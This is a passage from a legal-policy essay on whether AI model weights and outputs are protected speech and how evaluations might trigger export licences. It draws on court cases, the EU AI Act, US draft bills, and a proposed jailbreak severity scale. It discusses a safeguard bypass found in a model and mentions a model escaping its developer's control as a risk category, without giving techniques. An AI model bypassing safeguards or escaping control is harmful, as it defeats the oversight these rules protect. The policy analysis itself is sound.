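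The court left open the possibility that gun files can be speech. Defense Distributed had listed file types from plain text to design formats without explaining which ones the law restricted or what they conveyed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in the University of Richmond's law and technology journal, describes the ruling as a new test and a new obstacle for the company. An AI developer would more easily meet the test if it documented, before any lawsuit, what other researchers learn from its weights.

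Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the Third and Sixth Circuits. It cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that writing and communicating code is protected speech. That court's view would matter to an exporter because it hears many challenges to the Commerce Department. However, the government had conceded the point in *Green*. The petition reports that a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks.

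New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices asked for a response in September, which suggests that at least one of them was interested, and the state filed it on 25 November. At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

### Applying the tests to weights

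Unlike the material in these cases, model weights are set by training rather than written by a person. An engineer would learn almost nothing from looking at them, whereas Bernstein's colleagues could read Snuffle line by line. Under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, weights therefore have a weaker claim to protection than source code. An article in Lawfare accordingly argues there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them.

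People can learn from weights with the right tools. Researchers examine them to work out how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request, and they need the file itself to check a colleague's findings. A university laboratory that posts weights so others can reproduce an experiment is doing roughly what the Ninth Circuit described cryptographers doing. The Second Circuit accepted that object code can also inform programmers, so being hard to read does not rule out protection.

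Developers also deliberately choose what their models will say, for example on disputed political questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as the company's own expression, and a developer could argue that training a model involves similar choices. But this argument covers only part of what the weights contain, since a judge could accept that a model's political tone is expressive without accepting that its ability to break into a server is.

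A developer could also argue that weights are a tool for making speech, like a printing press. Governments once controlled books by licensing presses, and the First Amendment's drafters knew that history. Karn made a similar argument, citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Richey dismissed the comparison because that tax had singled out publications. By that reasoning, an AI developer would have a weaker case if Commerce restricted weights because of their use in hacking, and a stronger one if it restricted only models that produce language, since people use these to write. An article in Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models call for strict scrutiny, and distinguishes these models from ones trained on Go moves or protein folding.

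Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file could be speech in one transaction and not in another. If a company sent its weights to a subsidiary in Dublin to run on servers that answer customers' questions, it would probably fail to show any expressive use, because nobody there would study the numbers and the company's purpose would be to make a machine work. If it posted the same weights with a technical paper and invited criticism, it would have a much better case, and an order to hold back the release would look like a prior restraint. The test would therefore favor the more dangerous transaction, since a public release puts the model within reach of far more people. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told an agency of the Commerce Department that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

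Under current law, model weights are probably protected speech when researchers share them to communicate about how models work, and probably not when a company ships them as a functional product. A court could easily disagree with either conclusion.

### Vagle's proposal

Lawmakers do not have to wait until it is settled whether model weights are protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that this is unclear and argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

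The proposal is attractive because a government that wrongly assumes model weights are not speech can lose all its controls on them in one ruling. Judge Patel and the Ninth Circuit panel struck down the encryption rules on their face, which threatened the controls on dangerous exports as well as harmless ones. An export control system with proper safeguards could survive even if a future court held that weights are speech.

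Those safeguards might follow the *Freedman* rules. An export statute could state the ability that triggers the control, give officials a fixed number of days to decide, and require Commerce to go to court to defend a refusal. The government, not the developer, would then have the burden of proving that a model crossed the threshold. Congress would have to amend section 4821, at least for weights. A classified threshold would not fit easily into this system, because the developer could not check it.

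The Constitution might not require a full set of safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in parks needed clear standards and access to a court, but that officials did not have to bring the lawsuit themselves. Officials might also object that weights cannot be recalled once posted. *Freedman* partly addresses this by allowing the government to delay a release briefly while a judge decides, though not for months while agencies argue among themselves.

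### Hosted access and the right to receive information

Whether weights are protected speech does not matter when a company offers only hosted access. A licence requirement could instead affect the company's right to answer its customers' questions and the customers' right to ask them and receive the answers.

Courts have barely begun to decide whether a model's output is speech. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida trial judge issued a preliminary ruling against the idea, saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The judge did let the company being sued rely on its users' First Amendment rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes the ruling. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue instead, in *Intentionally Unintentional*, that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech, and that users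 can't have a right to receive speech that does not exist.

In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold replies in effect that the output is information the public has a right to receive. The Supreme Court protected listeners for their own sake in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. But a human being had written that propaganda, so Atkinson and colleagues can fairly say that *Lamont* doesn't settle whether the public has the same right to receive text that no human wrote. Their argument is less convincing when a user supplies the ideas and the model helps to express them, as when a lawyer asks it to redraft a brief.

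Another problem is that an export rule mainly restricts foreigners. In a 2020 case about aid groups, the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A Canadian programmer in Toronto therefore could not have brought a First Amendment claim against the June order, but one living in San Francisco could have, because foreigners living in the United States have speech rights.

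Anthropic could also have claimed a right of its own to communicate with people abroad. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to rules that made it harder for American film-makers to distribute documentaries overseas. The court rejected the argument that it should relax its scrutiny because the rules concerned foreign affairs. That decision still binds federal trial courts in California. To rely on it, Anthropic would first have had to show that Fable 5's answers were speech and that the speech was Anthropic's own.

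Americans also lost access in June, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The government would argue that it had not restricted Americans and that they could still use the company's other models. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny might accept that argument for an order that lasted 18 days. Users would have a stronger First Amendment claim against a permanent rule covering every leading model, because they would have no comparable alternative.

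thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using advanced AI are forms of protected expression. Ball also asked who outside the AI laboratories could sue. A good candidate would be an American who uses a model for research or writing and loses it entirely, because that person would not need Anthropic's cooperation and would not depend on the rights of anyone abroad.

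### How a capability threshold affects the test

If Commerce required a licence for any model that completes half of a set of simulated network attacks, the government could argue, much as the film studios did in *Corley*, that the rule restricts a model because of what it can do to a computer. An attack can take down a network whether or not anyone reads the model's output. A court would probably call the rule content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny.

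A rule could instead cover any model that answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. The government would then be restricting the model because of what it can tell people, and the harm would come from what they learned. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) suggests that a court would treat such a rule as content-based. In that case, Americans wanted to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful uses of international law, which a federal statute forbade because the training would pass on specialised knowledge. The Supreme Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny because whether the speakers broke the law depended on what they said.

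The Court nevertheless upheld the statute, deferring heavily to the government's judgement about terrorism. Content-based export rules might survive in the same way. But the statute covered only speech coordinated with named organisations, and speakers could still say the same things to anyone else. Requiring a licence for every foreign user would restrict far more speech, even though a far smaller proportion of the listeners would pose a threat.

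A capability rule is most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge in biology, because testers there rely heavily on written questions. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices come closer to measuring the real danger, but they would not make the rule content-neutral, because they still measure what people can do with information the model gave them.

Export rules based on hacking ability also carry some First Amendment risk. A model that breaks into a server by itself is acting, but one that explains a software flaw to a security engineer is giving information, and the same test may cover both. Commerce could reduce the risk by counting only the tasks a model carries out itself, though it would then miss a model that hacks poorly but teaches hacking very well.

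A rule based on safeguards would bring officials closer still to controlling what a model says. If a developer could avoid the licence requirement by making its model refuse more questions about certain subjects, the government would be rewarding those refusals. The stricter classifier that Anthropic added in June probably blocked some lawful answers about security. A threshold based on training computation would be the easiest to defend as content-neutral because it does not depend on what a model says.

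Commerce might rely on its motive, as the government did in *Karn*. That has become harder since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's rules for outdoor signs. The Supreme Court held that a law that distinguishes speech by topic on its face is content-based, even if the government had an innocent reason for it. If model outputs are speech, a published list of forbidden virology topics would invite the objection that it is content-based.

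The level of scrutiny also affects how much measurement error courts will accept. A precautionary rule that restricts every model testers cannot show to be below the capability threshold would restrict many that are below it. Under strict scrutiny, the Commerce Department would struggle to explain why it did not run more test tasks first. Intermediate scrutiny allows more caution, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025, for instance, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and accepted Congress's prediction that China might misuse Americans' data.

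### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

A government has already used export law to control publication of a dangerous laboratory result. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. He sent a paper describing the work to the journal *Science* in the United States.

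The American and Dutch governments responded differently. A US board, which could only advise, recommended in December 2011 that the journal leave out the details, then changed its mind the following March after seeing a revised version. The Dutch government said that Fouchier needed an export licence because European Union rules on dual-use items covered technology for producing dangerous viruses, and a manuscript describing the method counted as technology.

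Fouchier thought the requirement was wrong and at first said he would publish without a licence. He then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus kept litigating to establish that it had not needed a licence. It relied on two exemptions in the EU rules, one for basic scientific research and one for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons. It found that Fouchier had pursued a practical goal, making the virus airborne, by steps that went beyond what others had published. On that reasoning, scientists could lose the exemption by achieving a dangerous result, even with methods familiar to everyone in the field.

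The EU's list named the virus but set no threshold for airborne spread, and researchers had published work on H5N1 for years without being asked for export licences. The ferret result prompted officials to apply a broad existing rule to a particular paper, much as Amazon's test result prompted Lutnick to apply existing powers to Fable 5. Fouchier could not have known before the experiment worked that he would need permission to describe it.

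In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside the district court's judgment on procedural grounds. It reasoned that Erasmus had nothing left to appeal against because the government had granted the licence. The decision did not settle whether Dutch scientists need a licence to publish such work. An American court would readily have recognised Fouchier's paper as speech, since he wrote it for other people to read, and US export rules already exclude most research that scientists intend to publish.

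## Proposals for giving evaluations legal force

A law that gives an evaluation legal force must specify who runs the test, what a bad result triggers, who must prove the case in a dispute, and when the threshold changes. The European Union's AI Act does so for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties under it since August 2025. The Act regulates models offered on the EU market but does not control exports, so a company in Paris would not need permission under the Act to send a covered model's weights to Singapore.

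### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act calls for judging this with suitable technical tools and benchmarks but names none. Instead, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

The EU's notification threshold for training compute is a tenth of the one in the abandoned US export control entry for model weights and in China's draft. The developer of a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train would have to notify the European Commission, even though the model would be far below the US and Chinese thresholds.

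Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A developer that plans its training run in advance may therefore have to notify before the run ends. In the notification, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the developer has the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

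A developer could use evaluations here as a defence, by submitting test results that show how far its model trails the most advanced ones. Because the definition makes that comparison, a model just above 10^25 operations has a better case each year as the most advanced models move further ahead.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and computation, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The Annex doesn't assign them weights. In these cases the Commission has to justify the designation, and the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, whereas an American exporter generally has no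 comparable right to judicial review.

The developer can request a reassessment six months after such a designation if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states' governments, but it does not have to, because the threshold has no expiry date.

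A developer can still sell a model that enters the class, but it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Commission can run its own tests and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the compute presumption has had the most visible effect. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, but Meta refused. It is unclear whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or designated a model below the threshold, so the part of the law that depends on capability remains largely untested.

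### Four American drafts

The main US proposals of 2026 would control a model's release, which would affect customers both in the US and abroad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic wrote a fourth text, which leaked in October, and none of the four is law.

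| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval a developer needs for release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Discussion draft by three House members |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan |
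| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Ask a federal court to block a model | Leaked; Anthropic is revising it |

Schiff's bill, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the proposal that works most like an export licence. A developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it, so the developer would have to satisfy the regulator and bear any losses from delay. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

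Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test a model before the company used it, even internally. The company could not release a model that fell short of the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and said they still wanted comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, by which time companies would have released several more generations of models.

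The revised FRONTIER Act relies more on officials' judgement, because it sets no binding federal standard that a model could fail. It developed from H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that version as "a visibility bill at heart", though it also includes an emergency power. Under such a law, a bad audit gives officials a reason to act, but they must decide whether the results are bad enough to justify action.

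Anthropic's draft sets a definite and very high threshold. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prove its own case to a federal judge.

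Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the draft bill the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for safe models, so only Congress could revise the threshold.

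The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. If that bar extended to export orders, Lutnick could not have restricted Claude Fable 5 by letter in June and would have had to show a judge an imminent billion-dollar risk. He would probably have lost if he had relied on Amazon's report alone, but the public might have learned what else the government knew. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

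An older bill would have restricted exports more directly. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring advanced AI systems from interstate and "foreign commerce" until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme. Congress often uses the phrase "foreign commerce" simply to invoke its power over trade, but a ban worded this way would also restrict a system's export until it passed testing.

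### Choosing and paying the testers

The sharpest disagreement over these drafts concerns private testers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants verifiers who compete and are accountable for real-world outcomes. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that auditors would compete under Anthropic's draft by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but they may still choose not to rehire an evaluator who finds problems.

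Licensing verifiers would help. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act had CAISI license them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reports an industry group's fear that audits would expose trade secrets. But a licensed verifier still depends on whoever chooses and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would remove much of that dependence.

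The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. These centres have secure buildings and experience with AI, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST, the standards agency, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

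These centres would be independent of developers but less so of the government. They work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors one centre on the federation's list. They could still catch a badly designed test, which nobody outside the agency can do now. But an exporter would gain no new right to see or dispute its score, and the proposal would not by itself tie export licensing to the result.

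### Scoring a jailbreak

The trigger in June was a way past safeguards, which most of these designs handle poorly. Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
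- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Amazon's bypass would have scored low on capability gain, if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. Discoverability was presumably low too, as long as Amazon kept the method private. But nobody has published a test of the bypass's breadth, which was what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. An official using the scale would at least have known to request one.

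The draft gives no rule for combining the scores, and different rules can rank the same jailbreaks differently. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 10. One jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 9 on each of the other three criteria, while another scores 9 for capability gain and 5 on each of the others. The first looks worse if the scores are added (28 to 24), but the second looks worse if they are multiplied (1,125 to 729). Multiplication seems better here, since a famous and easy jailbreak does little damage if it provides no new capability.

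Even with a good formula, the scale would be an awkward trigger for a licence requirement, because a leak or a patch could suddenly change the score. Anthropic proposes using the scale to decide how quickly a developer must respond, with mitigations starting at once in the most severe cases. The scale would suit a legal deadline for repairs better than a licence requirement.

### A combined design, applied to one model

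An export rule could combine parts of these proposals. It would use computation to select models for testing, and an independent evaluation would create a presumption that the developer could rebut. A panel would then decide, and the threshold would expire unless the panel renewed it. The rule would cover unpublished weights, while safeguard rules would cover hosted access.

If Congress required a test for any model above 10^25 operations, the model that needed 1.2 × 10^25 would have to be tested. Crossing the compute threshold would have no other effect, so a harmless model would only be delayed. A public body would assign the tester and pay it from a common fund. The rule would set the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and would allow the tester to train the model further, as a buyer of the weights could.

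Suppose the legal threshold is a 50 per cent success rate on hacking tasks, and a model solves 222 of the tester's 400 tasks. A score of 217 or more gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above half, so the presumption applies and the weights need an export licence.

The developer gets 20 days to reply. Its security-cleared expert finds that 40 of the tasks depend on the same flaw and that the model solved all of them. If the panel counts those 40 as one task, the score becomes 183 out of 361, or 51 per cent, which proves very little. The panel orders 400 new tasks that avoid this repetition, and the model solves 196. The combined result is 379 out of 761, just under 50 per cent.

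After 800 tasks, nobody can say which side of the threshold the model is on, so the burden of proof decides the case. Export controls still apply to the weights if the developer must disprove the presumption, but not if Commerce must prove the capability. Keeping the burden on the developer is defensible for weights, because nobody can recall them after export. It would be much harder to defend for hosted access, which a provider can cut off later.

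The panel also needs results from foreign models to weigh foreign availability. The threshold should lapse after a year because rivals catch up. The panel could renew it only by showing that comparable models were still hard to get, whereas officials in the 1990s could leave an outdated computer limit in force by doing nothing.

This procedure would be slow, taking 80 days: 30 for the first test, 20 for the reply, and 30 for the second test and the decision. A shortage of testers could delay it further or make it ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency could miss deadlines and let models be released without evaluation. Under the combined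 design, a missed deadline could instead extend the hold on exporting weights while the company sold hosted access.

Selecting models by compute would also miss a small model trained intensively for hacking. The panel would need a power like the European Commission's to call in a model below the compute threshold, and the government would have to explain why it was called in. Congress would have to legislate for most of these measures, including mandatory testing, a right to go to court and the speech safeguards that a licence to publish weights might require.

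### The case for counting computation alone

A government could require a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained above a compute threshold, without testing the model's capabilities. The developer would know before training whether it would need a licence, and the choice of test prompts or tasks could not change that. Vague triggers can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them.

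Such a rule would cover many harmless models, but these mistakes might do little harm, because companies that sell hosted access from American servers rarely need to send their weights to customers abroad. Most of the burden would fall on overseas data centres and foreign employees, and the rule could exempt secure facilities and vetted staff. If those exemptions worked, the extra accuracy of an evaluation might not justify spending 80 days and convening a panel. The argument weakens as computation becomes a less reliable indicator of danger, and it fails for hosted access, where a needless restriction can cut off millions of users.

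### Acting within hours

The case for official discretion is strongest in an emergency. Lutnick's order came a day after the Treasury Secretary heard about the Fable 5 bypass. If the bypass had exposed a new way to shut down power grids, few people would have wanted to wait for a panel. Discretion also lets officials respond to dangers that no benchmark covers, or to intelligence they cannot share with a developer.

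The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the new bills, would still let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before its testing rules took effect. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the power as limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but officials would have to judge which models meet that description.

A time limit would let Commerce act quickly while making officials produce their evidence. For example, Commerce could restrict a model at once, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless the panel had seen the test results and agreed to extend it. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on 26 June, four days before Lutnick lifted it, unless he had shown the panel the NSA's review.
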